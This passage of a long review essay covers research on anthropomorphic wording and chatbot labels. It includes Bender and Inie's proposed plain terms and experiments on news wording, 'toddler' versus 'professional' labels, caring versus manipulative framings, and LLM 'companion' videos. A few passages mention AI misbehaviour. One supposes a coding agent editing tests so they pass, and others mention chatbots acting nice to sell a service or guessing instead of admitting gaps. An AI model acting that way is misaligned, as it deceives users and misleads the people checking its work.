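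Talk of danger changed more clearly. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of frames about warnings tripled. Two annotators also read 400 sentences with a danger-related frame, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. References to broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled.

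The articles end in May 2023, so they can't tell us how journalists write about the agents and reasoning models of 2026.

### Eight kinds of human-like wording

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender give a more complete list in a February 2026 article in *First Monday*, which sorts anthropomorphic wording into eight categories. *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises the categories. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), a newsletter piece for general readers, goes through them and suggests substitutes. The table combines examples from these two summaries.

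| Category | Example | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles | None, since computers have no emotions to describe |
| Communication | chatbot; answer | conversation simulator; output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
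| Human roles | tutor; co-creator | A description of the tool or product and its function |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

In the AnthroScore paper, Cheng and colleagues recommend writing that a model's performance is poor rather than that the model struggles. Bender and Inie suggest replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they like how unpleasant the acronym sounds, and they invite readers to send better ideas.

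Some of these substitutes are more useful to readers than others. "Conversation simulator" would help Daniel, who took the chatbot's confident tone as a sign that it knew the deadline, because a simulator can produce the tone without the knowledge. "Undesirable output", Bender and Inie's replacement for "hallucination", is less useful. Rude replies and needless refusals are undesirable too, so readers wouldn't know from the phrase to watch for invented facts. They chose it because the same process produces every output, and only the people reading the text divide it into good and bad. That is accurate, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know what a bad one looks like.

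The table also mixes verbs and nouns, which could affect readers differently. A verb such as "remembers" attributes one ability to a system but leaves open what the system is, so the reader might picture a person, a dog or a filing cabinet. A noun such as "tutor" is an explicit metaphor. It names the familiar thing the system is being compared to, and brings along whatever the reader believes about tutors, for example that they know their subject and notice when a pupil is lost.

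Companies also use explicit metaphors. *Désanthropomorphiser l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes a document that Anthropic uses in training Claude, which compares Claude to a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor, a lawyer and a financial adviser. Daniel thought of his chatbot in much the same way without having read any such document. But the experiments on wording have mainly changed verbs and technical terms, so they provide little evidence about the effect of comparisons like this one.

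### Choosing between two products

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two shopping apps, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. In the human-like version, a restaurant app "understands" the user's preferences and "remembers" past ratings. In the plain version, it "creates a model" of the preferences and "stores" the ratings.

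For each pair of products, the 954 participants, recruited through Prolific, read a human-like description of one, chosen at random, and a plain description of the other. They then said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, which they thought would give its users better output, or both. The researchers ran the experiment twice, using a different kind of human-like wording the second time. The restaurant app's description, for instance, used verbs of thinking in the first run and verbs of independent action in the second.

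When asked about their own use, people chose the product described in human-like wording in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51%. The figure was also 51% for the question about output. Neither result differs significantly from an even split, so they don't show that human-like wording increases trust. Bender and Inie, who both argue against such wording, were among the researchers who published this result, though it doesn't support their case.

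Some differences between products aren't visible in the average. The table shows the total counts from both rounds for the question about people's own use. In each row, the rival product had the opposite kind of description.

| First product (and its rival) | Chose the first product when its description was human-like | Chose it when its description was plain |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant recommender (share-trading app) | 70% | 58% |
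| Budget planner (email organiser) | 66% | 55% |
| Self-driving truck (overnight bus) | 58% | 58% |
| Sea-patrol drone (land-surveillance drone) | 44% | 51% |
| Legal system for juries (for lawyers) | 47% | 50% |
| Dementia detector (skin diagnosis tool) | 48% | 48% |
| Language tutor (academic mentor) | 51% | 52% |
| App for restocking basic clothes (rival shopping app) | 21% | 19% |

Human-like wording helped the recommenders and the personal assistants by a fair amount. Both p-values were .004, low enough to take seriously even with eight pairs tested. When asked which product gives better output, people still significantly preferred the human-like version only for the recommenders, and the preference was weaker. People significantly preferred the plain descriptions of the drones in the first round but not in the second. Perhaps people like an assistant that "understands" them and dislike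 a weapon that acts by itself, but Inie and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this.

They also report an odd result for the legal products, where people seemed to prefer the plain description of one and the human-like description of the other. Those two descriptions always appeared together, and 346 people saw that pair while 274 saw the reverse. Both descriptions were chosen more often in total because more people saw them, which is enough to explain the pattern. Within each group, the wording made a difference of about three points.

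Some participants' comments showed that they didn't realise the plainly described products were AI. One trusted an email organiser that ran on "automatic pattern matching" more than they would trust "any AI". Another expected a legal system to be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, when the description had only replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks". The plain terms removed a warning for these readers, since anyone who is wary of AI because it makes things up should be equally wary of those products.

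The design has a weakness as a test of trust, because participants had to choose one product even if they trusted neither. Many said they had picked the lesser of two evils, usually the product that would do less harm if it failed. A choice between the products would not show whether a wording made people trust both more. Some explicit metaphors also appeared in both versions of the descriptions. The share-trading app was always a "stock broker" and the language app always a "tutor", so the experiment couldn't show what difference those nouns make.

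In a related experiment, John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2025) examined whether it matters if people call automotive AI "trustworthy", a word for people, or "reliable", a word that suits machines. According to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), this wording didn't affect judgements of the products overall, though the effect may depend on the technology and on what researchers measure.

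### Matched reading packets

Hou and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which participants read more text and answered questions about AI both before and after reading. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and excluded anyone with a background in computer science. Each participant read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles, with a short quiz after each article. The researchers dropped people who got fewer than seven of the nine quiz questions right, which left 815.

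Four of the five packets formed two matched pairs. One pair was about LLMs and drew on a technical explainer, a magazine feature and an OpenAI announcement. The other was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix and Amazon. The packets in each pair gave the same facts in different wording. For the plain version, the researchers replaced verbs associated with people, or rewrote sentences so that people used the system rather than the system acting by itself. For example, according to the human-like packet, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while according to the plain one, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

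As a check on the method, the fifth packet contained unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. If even these articles changed nobody's mind, finding no effect from a few verbs would mean very little.

The 13 outcomes covered five topics:

- how much responsibility the user, the developer and the AI system each bear when something goes wrong (three outcomes)
- whether humans could lose control of AI (one)
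- whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers, experts and human company (six, plus their combined score)
- how well safety testing works (one)
- whether AI is good or bad for society (one)

The effect of the wording on each outcome is a difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, human-like packet) − (after − before, plain packet)

The subtraction matters because reading any article about AI may change opinions. The table shows the average change on three of the outcomes, all measured on five-point scales.

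| | LLMs, human-like | LLMs, plain | Recommenders, human-like | Recommenders, plain | Dangers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans could lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

None of the 13 outcomes differed significantly between the two packets in each pair. The closest to significance was whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years (p = .052 for the LLM packets). With 13 outcomes and two technologies, one result that close is unsurprising.

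The articles about danger, by contrast, made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, and the later ones might have been harder to agree with. But the other four groups answered the same questions and became more confident, so the articles are the more likely cause. The questions about losing control also differed. The later ones contained stronger claims, such as that people might be unable to turn off an advanced system, and agreement fell in every group. It fell least among those who had read about the dangers, though Hou and colleagues compared that group only with its own earlier answers and found the evidence inconclusive.

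They also asked participants to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and counted the human-like phrases. The human-like LLM packet didn't lead people to use more of these phrases than the plain one did. Hou and colleagues say there is strong evidence that the articles about danger did increase them, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.7, is in the range they treat as inconclusive elsewhere.

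### What a Bayes factor adds

A p-value can't show that an effect is absent. For the question about society, the comparison between the two LLM packets had a p-value of .93, which means that the data would be unsurprising if the wording had no effect. But an experiment with ten participants could easily give the same p-value, simply because it was too small to detect anything. A Bayes factor can separate these two cases, because it compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

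BF₀₁ = P(data | the wording has no effect) ÷ P(data | the wording has some effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 means the data are equally likely under both hypotheses. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. An experiment with ten participants would usually give an inconclusive result.

To calculate the bottom of the fraction, researchers have to define "some effect". Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one eighth of the scale's width, which is half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed that if the wording matters, there is roughly a two in three chance that it moves the average answer by half a point or less in either direction.

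With the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes had Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2 in favour of no effect, and the other, whether AI will match teachers, was inconclusive. The Bayes factor for the question about society was 8.2, so if an effect and no effect were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect would now be about 89% (8.2 ÷ 9.2). For the articles about danger, the evidence favoured an effect. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions about AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, and the equivalent figure for safety testing was about 37.

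The results depend considerably on the size of the assumed effect, however. With the standard deviation set at one eighth of the scale, seven of the 13 outcomes for the LLM packets favoured no effect. When Hou and colleagues halved it, only two did. A hypothesis of small effects predicts nearly the same results as a hypothesis of none, so 337 readers aren't enough to distinguish the two. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large shifts but only weak evidence against small ones. On the questions about doctors and teachers, where the assumed standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points, it could have missed an effect of a few points, like those in the crime experiments.

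Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could still matter if millions of people read such wording for years. Their participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, and 89% had used a chatbot before. Wording might have more influence on newcomers. Both packets kept terms such as "AI" and "deep learning", so the experiment didn't test the effect of dropping them.

The experiment's main limitation for studying calibration is that participants only answered questions about AI in society. They never had to decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer, so the experiment didn't measure overreliance or underreliance. Inie and colleagues asked about trust more directly, but the products in their study didn't exist, so participants had no output to judge.

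### The argument over plain terms

These results bear on a dispute over whether to describe AI systems in human terms. Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that journalists, researchers and everyone else should stop doing so. Their first argument is about accuracy and draws on a 1976 essay by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott complained that a programmer who names the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

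They also argue that the wording hides the people responsible. "ChatGPT helps the students" mentions neither the company that built the product nor the students' decision to use it. Finally, they say human-like language promotes misplaced trust and overreliance, especially among vulnerable people. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes similar claims about reliance and responsibility in relation to public policy.

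Bender and Inie could reasonably want an inaccurate description corrected even if experiments showed that it misled nobody.

The claim about trust is empirical, and the evidence so far is against a general effect. Human-like verbs made people more willing to trust some products but not others. Neither experiment tested whether such verbs lead people to accept wrong answers, or how they affect children or people prone to delusions, whom Bender and Inie have in mind when they write about disastrous conversations with chatbots.

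Hou and colleagues partly tested the claim about responsibility. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. The human-like packets didn't lead people to blame the AI more (a Bayes factor of 7.3 in favour of no effect) or the developer less (6.4). Legislators and procurement officers might still write worse rules if they borrow the vocabulary, but that possibility, which is closer to Brookings's concern, can't be settled by a survey of the public.

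Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, doubts that describing AI in human terms misleads anyone. He sees little difference between saying that AI is "good at" a task and saying that it is "good for" the task, as Bender and Inie recommend. He points out that people also talk about pets, appliances and the weather in human terms without committing to a view of what those things are.

The experiments support his view, though they are limited. An earlier paper on language research, *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), suggested that a researcher who reads that a model "answers" a question will probably know what the metaphor means, but a lay reader may not. Hou and colleagues recruited only people without a computing background, so they tested roughly the readers who should have been most at risk of being misled.

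Most people know from experience that a storm isn't really angry, but a chatbot's fluent text can make it seem human before any journalist describes it. This could explain why editing the articles made so little difference. Readers may already have got the impression of a mind from using the product, and plain terms in the news would then come too late to prevent it.

Some critics therefore want to change the products instead. Guillaud finds Bender and Inie's proposal stimulating but hard to put into practice, and turns to the idea that companies should stop chatbots from presenting themselves as people, for example by saying "I". He cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks that human-like behaviour confuses users about how much to trust what they read. Amanda Askell, who is responsible for Claude's character at Anthropic, disagrees. In her view a mere tool has no judgement,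 and a wrench will never tell anyone that they shouldn't build something. She wants Claude to be human enough to explain its limits and justify a refusal. Her argument is about design, but it also applies to description, since someone who thinks of a chatbot as a tool will not expect it to object.

Another defence of human terms is that they help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. As Freire and colleagues explain it, this is the most effective way to predict some systems, whatever is going on inside them. Someone playing a chess program will do better by assuming that it wants to win than by thinking about its code. The same may hold for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make some software pass its tests. If she thinks of the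 agent as trying to get the tests to pass, she may realise that it could edit them, and check whether it did.

Bender and Inie would replace "goal" with "success condition". That term could prompt the same check in someone who knows that software may meet a condition in unintended ways. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" is less helpful here, because a programmer would learn from it to be careful but not what to look for.

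Freire and colleagues distinguish "as-if" descriptions of this kind from the stronger claim that a system has intentions or understanding, which would need its own evidence. The distinction matters for users because they can mispredict what a chatbot will do if they are wrong about its goal. Daniel, for example, assumes that his chatbot wants to help him, so he expects warnings that it may not give.

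## How a label sets expectations before use

Participants in the experiments on news wording read about products but didn't use them. Other researchers have labeled a chatbot as, for example, a "toddler" or a "trained professional", let people talk to it, and then asked what they thought of it. These labels changed opinions more than the news wording did, though sometimes in the opposite direction from the one the label suggests.

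### Towards the label or away from it

A label gives the user an expectation, which using the chatbot then confirms or contradicts. Psychologists have two rival theories about how the expectation affects the user's judgement. According to assimilation theory, people see roughly what they expected, so their judgement moves towards the expectation. According to contrast theory, they react to the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a chatbot that beats a low expectation seems better than it would have with no prior expectation.

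Suppose a housing charity introduces its chatbot as an expert in tenancy law, and the chatbot gives Daniel the wrong deadline. Assimilation theory predicts that he will overlook the mistake or put it down to the way he asked. Contrast theory predicts that he will judge the chatbot more harshly than if the charity had called it a trainee. A simple formula covers both cases:

rating after use = *E* + *k*(*X* − *E*)

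A user's rating of a labeled chatbot can be modeled as *E* + *k*(*X* − *E*), where *E* is the rating he would give without a label and *X* is the rating the label led him to expect. *k* is positive when the label pulls his rating toward what he expected (assimilation) and negative when it pushes his rating away (contrast). Suppose he would give a chatbot's answers 3 out of 5 without a label, "expert" leads him to expect 4.5, and "trainee" leads him to expect 2. If *k* is 0.4, he rates the same answers 3.6 under the "expert" label and 2.6 under "trainee". If *k* is −0.4, he rates them 2.4 under "expert" and 3.4 under "trainee".

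Contrast happens only if the user notices the gap. Daniel will learn that the deadline is wrong if he looks it up or his landlord disputes it. Until then, the answer reads well and seems to confirm that the chatbot is an expert. So even if people punish experts for their mistakes, this won't protect people from mistakes they can't see.

Pleasant and unpleasant surprises may also have unequal effects. *Expectancy violations theory*, developed by the communication researcher Judee Burgoon, holds that a surprise draws attention to whether an event is good or bad. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) explains that a pleasant surprise can therefore improve people's opinion of a partner more than pleasant behaviour they expected. In a 2016 experiment by Burgoon and colleagues, people found the partner that pleasantly surprised them more appealing to work with than any other, including human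 partners.

### The toddler that booked flights

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the two theories against each other in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk planned a holiday by typing to what they believed was a chatbot. They had to compare New York, Berlin and Paris, then choose a hotel and flights from Montreal.

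One of five customer-support professionals played the chatbot in each conversation, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz design. The operators wrote in a neutral tone, chose hotels and flights from a fixed database, and told participants when they didn't have the information. They didn't know which label a participant had seen.

In a preliminary survey, 50 people rated each candidate label for warmth and competence. Khadpe and colleagues then picked one for each combination: "trained professional travel assistant" (competent and warm), "shrewd travel executive" (competent and cold), "toddler" (incompetent and warm) and "inexperienced teenager" (incompetent and cold). Participants read a single sentence saying that the bot was modelled after one of these, and a control group saw no label.

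The first study had 140 participants, after the researchers excluded 13 who suspected they were talking to a person. The table compares the two labels that suggest incompetence with the two that suggest competence, on five-point scales. The last column gives η², the share of the variation between people that the competence suggested by the label accounts for. The bottom row comes from a separate study of 80 people who read a label but never used the chatbot.

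| | Incompetent labels | Competent labels | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 | 0.12 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 | 0.06 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 | 0.19 |
| Interest in trying it (never used it) | 1.50 | 2.95 | 0.34 |

People expected less of the chatbots described as a toddler or a teenager, then rated them higher. In the formula, a difference of 0.69 in expected usability became −0.44 after use, so *k* was about −0.6. This is a substantial contrast effect for a one-sentence description and a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes.

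Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes, but their figures suggest something milder. Usability ratings rose from 3.10 to 3.58 for the "professional" and from 2.41 to 4.02 in the other group, so both did better than people expected. The "professional" had less room to exceed expectations. The study is good evidence that underselling a capable chatbot helps, but it didn't test a supposed expert that gets things wrong, because the operators did the job well. Khadpe and colleagues leave failed tasks to future research.

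The incompetent labels changed what people expected, but the competent labels made little difference. The control group's expected usability was 2.99, close to the competent group's 3.10, so people already assumed that a chatbot would be fairly competent.

Warmth followed a different pattern. Before use, people expected more warmth from chatbots with warm labels than from those with cold ones (3.53 compared with 2.71). Afterwards, the ratings were 3.64 and 3.50, which is not a significant difference. But people said they were more willing to cooperate with a chatbot that had a warm label (4.23 compared with 3.85). They also wrote more to it (101 words compared with 82) and talked to it for about four minutes longer. Khadpe and colleagues count this as partial support for assimilation, which is right because the label affected how people treated the chatbot but hardly affected how warm they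 found it. The longer conversations don't show whether people believed what the chatbot told them.

In a second study, 120 people each saw either one of five warm labels that implied different levels of competence, or no label. Intention to keep using the chatbot averaged 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". Khadpe and colleagues describe a steady decline as competence rises, but every significant difference between labels involved "toddler". Willingness to cooperate did not decline steadily. It was highest for "toddler" (4.50) but lowest for the next least competent label, "middle schooler" (3.52). With about 20 people per label, these averages are imprecise.

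The first study found no sign that people were more inclined to keep using the chatbot when it was labelled a toddler than when it was labelled an inexperienced teenager. This gives some reason to doubt that people simply enjoyed the idea of a toddler comparing hotel packages.

In the study without a conversation, people were more interested in trying a chatbot when its label suggested competence. Interest was 3.35 for the trained professional, 2.55 for the shrewd executive, 1.63 for the toddler and 1.38 for the teenager. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting users with a competent label and lowering their expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having the chatbot mention that it is still learning. They also asked people to rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots, including Replika and Microsoft's Tay. Raters thought the descriptions implied about as much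 competence as "recent graduate" or "trained professional". Companies have a reason to promise competence whether or not their products are competent, so users can't infer much from the promise.

### A caring chatbot and a manipulative one

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and two colleagues varied what people believed about a chatbot's motives rather than its ability. Their 310 participants talked to a mental health chatbot and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American, the researchers told one group beforehand that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service.

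Only the motive label differed between the groups. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, for 160 participants. The other 150 used a version of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

| | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
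| GPT-3: gives effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| ELIZA: gives effective mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

With GPT-3, ratings moved towards the label. All three differences were statistically significant (p = .0005 for trust). With ELIZA, the label had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. ELIZA's scores were close to the bottom of the scale, so a bad label could hardly have lowered them, but a good label didn't raise them either, though there was plenty of room.

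The GPT-3 ratings of general helpfulness did not follow the pattern. The groups didn't differ significantly, and the manipulative group's average (4.50) was slightly above the no-motives group's (4.24). People can apparently suspect a chatbot's motives and still find it useful.

Participants were also more willing to believe good things about the chatbot than bad. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Liu suggests that the warning encouraged people to form their own opinion.

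The differences were much larger when the researchers grouped people by what they ended up believing. Those who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, while those who thought it was manipulative rated it at 2.38. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and a bad conversation could easily produce both the suspicion and the low rating. The ELIZA results suggest that something like this happened, because people who saw a caring motive trusted that program more than those who saw a manipulative one (3.13 versus 1.35), even though the labels had made no difference to trust.

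MIT News also reports a feedback loop. Users who believe that the chatbot cares write more warmly, and a language model tends to match the tone of the text it receives. The warm reply then confirms their belief. A label could therefore become partly true because users believe it.

To test this, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used two programs to score how positive or negative each message was. The evidence is better for a downward spiral than for an upward one. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative as the conversation went on, according to both programs. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, but the trend was significant with only one program (p = .04) and not quite significant with the other (p = .06). These users' messages showed no trend, and a loop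 needs both sides to change. The ELIZA conversations showed no trend in either group, as expected from a program that follows fixed rules.

Even the downward spiral has another explanation. The researchers asked people about the chatbot's motives after the conversation, so people may have judged the chatbot manipulative because the conversation had gone badly.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

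The GPT-3 result looks like assimilation, and the result from Khadpe and colleagues looks like contrast. The two effects are similar in size. The caring label raised trust by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with the manipulative label, and the competent labels lowered people's intention to keep using the travel chatbot by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with the incompetent ones.

One difference is that users could see for themselves how competent the chatbot was, but not what its motives were. Someone planning a trip finds out within minutes whether it can find a flight on the right day. A kind sentence, though, would fit both a chatbot that cares about you and one that wants to sell you something, so people have to interpret it, and they can use the label to do that. Thibodeau and Boroditsky proposed much the same mechanism for the beast and virus metaphors. It would also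 explain why the warm labels in the travel study, unlike the competent ones, made people more cooperative.

The size of the gap may matter as well. In the early 1960s the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland argued that people see an opinion close to their own as closer than it is, and a distant one as further away. If the same is true of labels, a nearly right label would lead to assimilation and an absurd one to contrast. "Caring" was a plausible label for GPT-3, but "toddler" was an absurd one for a chatbot that could compare hotel packages. ELIZA doesn't fit this idea easily. "Caring" was far from accurate for such a crude program, yet people trusted it about as much as when it was described without a motive (1.83 and 1.88). The only hint of contrast is that people were more frustrated when they expected care than when they expected manipulation (14.4 and 11.4 out of 20, with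 p = .03 for the comparison of all three groups). With more than 20 measures, one result of that strength could be due to chance.

A third possibility, if the feedback loop exists, is that people who expected a caring chatbot had a better conversation, which would make their higher ratings partly accurate. This couldn't have happened in the travel study, because the operators had instructions to stay neutral.

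The studies also measured different outcomes. Khadpe and colleagues measured usability and willingness to keep using the chatbot, and they mention trustworthiness as a topic for later studies. A user can be delighted when a chatbot described as a toddler finds them a hotel, and still not trust it with their credit card.

I think what users can see explains the most. An experiment to settle this would have to vary claims about ability and motive for the same chatbot.

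If it is right, the label "expert" should affect users differently depending on the task. Someone planning a trip can quickly tell when the chatbot's advice is poor, but someone asking about tenancy law can't judge the deadline it gives without looking it up. For factual questions like Daniel's, the label should therefore raise his opinion of the chatbot, and contrast should set in only after he finds a mistake.

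### Gods, dogs and avocados

Most labels in these experiments describe a kind of person. *Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) used a wider range, based on the "great chain of being", an old ranking of everything from God down to stones that Lakoff and the literary scholar Mark Turner had used to analyse metaphors. The chatbot appeared as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, each with a picture and suitable lines. The dog said "woof woof", and God introduced himself as "the lord thy god". A control group saw a plain chatbot.

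The 341 participants were crowdworkers who did small jobs the chatbot gave them. Some classified the beaks of birds in photographs, and others looked up a bird's family or species on Wikipedia. Trust did not differ significantly between the representations, with averages all between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 5 for both jobs. The representation also did not affect how accurately or quickly people worked.

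The metaphor affected how the work felt. People found the chatbot presented as God less usable than the plain chatbot and reported that it took more mental effort. The book took less effort than God, the professional or the avocado, but people enjoyed it less than the dog, the professional or the plain chatbot. Jung and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot from God and felt let down, which would be a contrast effect, and that crowdworkers value their independence and disliked taking instructions from a deity.

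This study is a weak test of whether an oracle-like label makes people trust a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot asked the questions and the participants answered them. It was also small, with about 57 people per representation, so it could easily have missed a difference in trust of less than half a point.

### Voice assistants with more than one role

Two studies of voice assistants separate a metaphor's name from the way of speaking that goes with it. The earlier one, *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Dubiel and Leiva, 2024), used recorded conversations between a user and an assistant called Z, which were played to 240 regular users of voice assistants. In conversations about exercise, Z spoke as a doctor or a health encyclopedia. In those about life insurance, it spoke as a financial adviser or a calculator. The human versions were chatty,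 while the non-human ones were more formal and cited sources. Half the participants also heard a sentence naming the metaphor, adapted from the one in the travel study.

Averaged over both topics, trust was 5.62 out of 7 for the human versions and 5.58 for the non-human ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = .019) but too small to matter, and it was not significant for either topic alone. Naming the metaphor didn't detectably change it. People found the doctor slightly more enjoyable than the encyclopedia. Versions that cited sources were trusted no more than those that didn't.

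The later study tried changing the metaphor with the task. Desai, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces*, asked 130 people how formal and how dominant they imagined 20 characters to be, and how formal and dominant a voice assistant should be in 20 situations. They then looked for the character closest to each type of situation:

distance = √[(difference in formality)² + (difference in dominance)²]

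The closest match for commands was a genie, at a distance of 0.11. For information it was the computer from *Star Trek* (0.63), for social conversation an admirer (0.50), and for recovering from errors a search engine (0.30). These matches concern only manners, so a genie suits commands because people imagine it as neither very formal nor very bossy, whatever they think of its accuracy.

Next, 91 people listened to an assistant that switched between these four roles and to one that used Google Assistant's actual replies. Nobody told them about the metaphors. They found the switching assistant more enjoyable (5.29 versus 4.79 out of 7) and more likeable, and were more inclined to use it. Trust was nearly the same, at 5.64 for the switching assistant and 5.63 for the other.

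The switching assistant also gave a more useful answer to one question. When the user asked how old Johnny Walker was, it gave the age of the whisky brand and then asked whether he meant the fighter, while Google's version listed the ages of two whiskies. People may therefore have preferred the switching assistant partly for its help rather than its metaphor, which makes the lack of difference in trust more striking. But in both studies people only listened to somebody else's conversation, so they had nothing at stake and no answer to act on.

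### Ratings and answers

None of these systems was much like a current chatbot. Human operators played the travel assistant, Jung and colleagues' chatbot followed a script, the voice assistants were recordings, and GPT-3 is six years old. The travel study is still relevant in one respect, because current chatbots can plan a holiday about as competently as its operators did. But the operators said when they lacked information, whereas some current models usually guess. A guess hides the gap between expectation and performance, so contrast may be weaker with these models than it was with the operators.

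More recent work suggests that the same presentation can affect people differently. *Watching AI Think* (2026) examined chatbots that display their "thinking" before replying to someone's personal problem. When the thinking sounded like an expert's, some participants said it made them trust the suggestions and want to follow them. Others said it led them to expect more personal or sophisticated advice than they got. These individual comments can't show which reaction is more common, but they illustrate how an average could hide both.

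The larger gap is that none of the experiments counted how many wrong answers people accepted. They measured only liking, usability, intention to use and perceived trustworthiness. The GPT-3 study is still relevant to calibration, because three groups rated the same chatbot's trustworthiness at 3.8, 4.6 and 5.1, and at most one of those ratings can be right.

The labels also give users little help in deciding which answers to check. "Caring" gives them none, and "toddler" suggests checking every answer. Measuring how a label affects reliance requires an experiment in which people decide whether to use particular answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes one, in which people watched a video presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions and then answered factual questions with a model's help.

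## From beliefs about the machine to reliance on its answers

Allison Chen, Sunnie Kim and five colleagues ran two experiments for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In the first, they measured what people believed about LLMs after watching a short video. In the second, they also measured how often people accepted a model's answers. The videos changed people's beliefs in both experiments but had almost no effect on how often people accepted the answers.

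### Three videos about the same technology

Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in only one part, where the machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video explained which tasks a model is good for, and the companion video described LLMs as potential social partners with intentions of their own. Chen and colleagues based these parts on Dennett's work. Besides the intentional stance, he described a physical stance, which explains a system by its workings, and a design stance, which explains it by its purpose.

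In November 2024, researchers showed either one of the videos or no video to 470 American adults with no background in computer science. The participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, to what extent LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The researchers sorted the capacities into three categories using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people rate similarly.

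| | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like LLMs are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. It can't have persuaded many people that chatbots have feelings, since 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale. But the difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Viewers had apparently carried over other expectations about companions, as a metaphor would lead them to do. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a short conference paper, had described the same effect.

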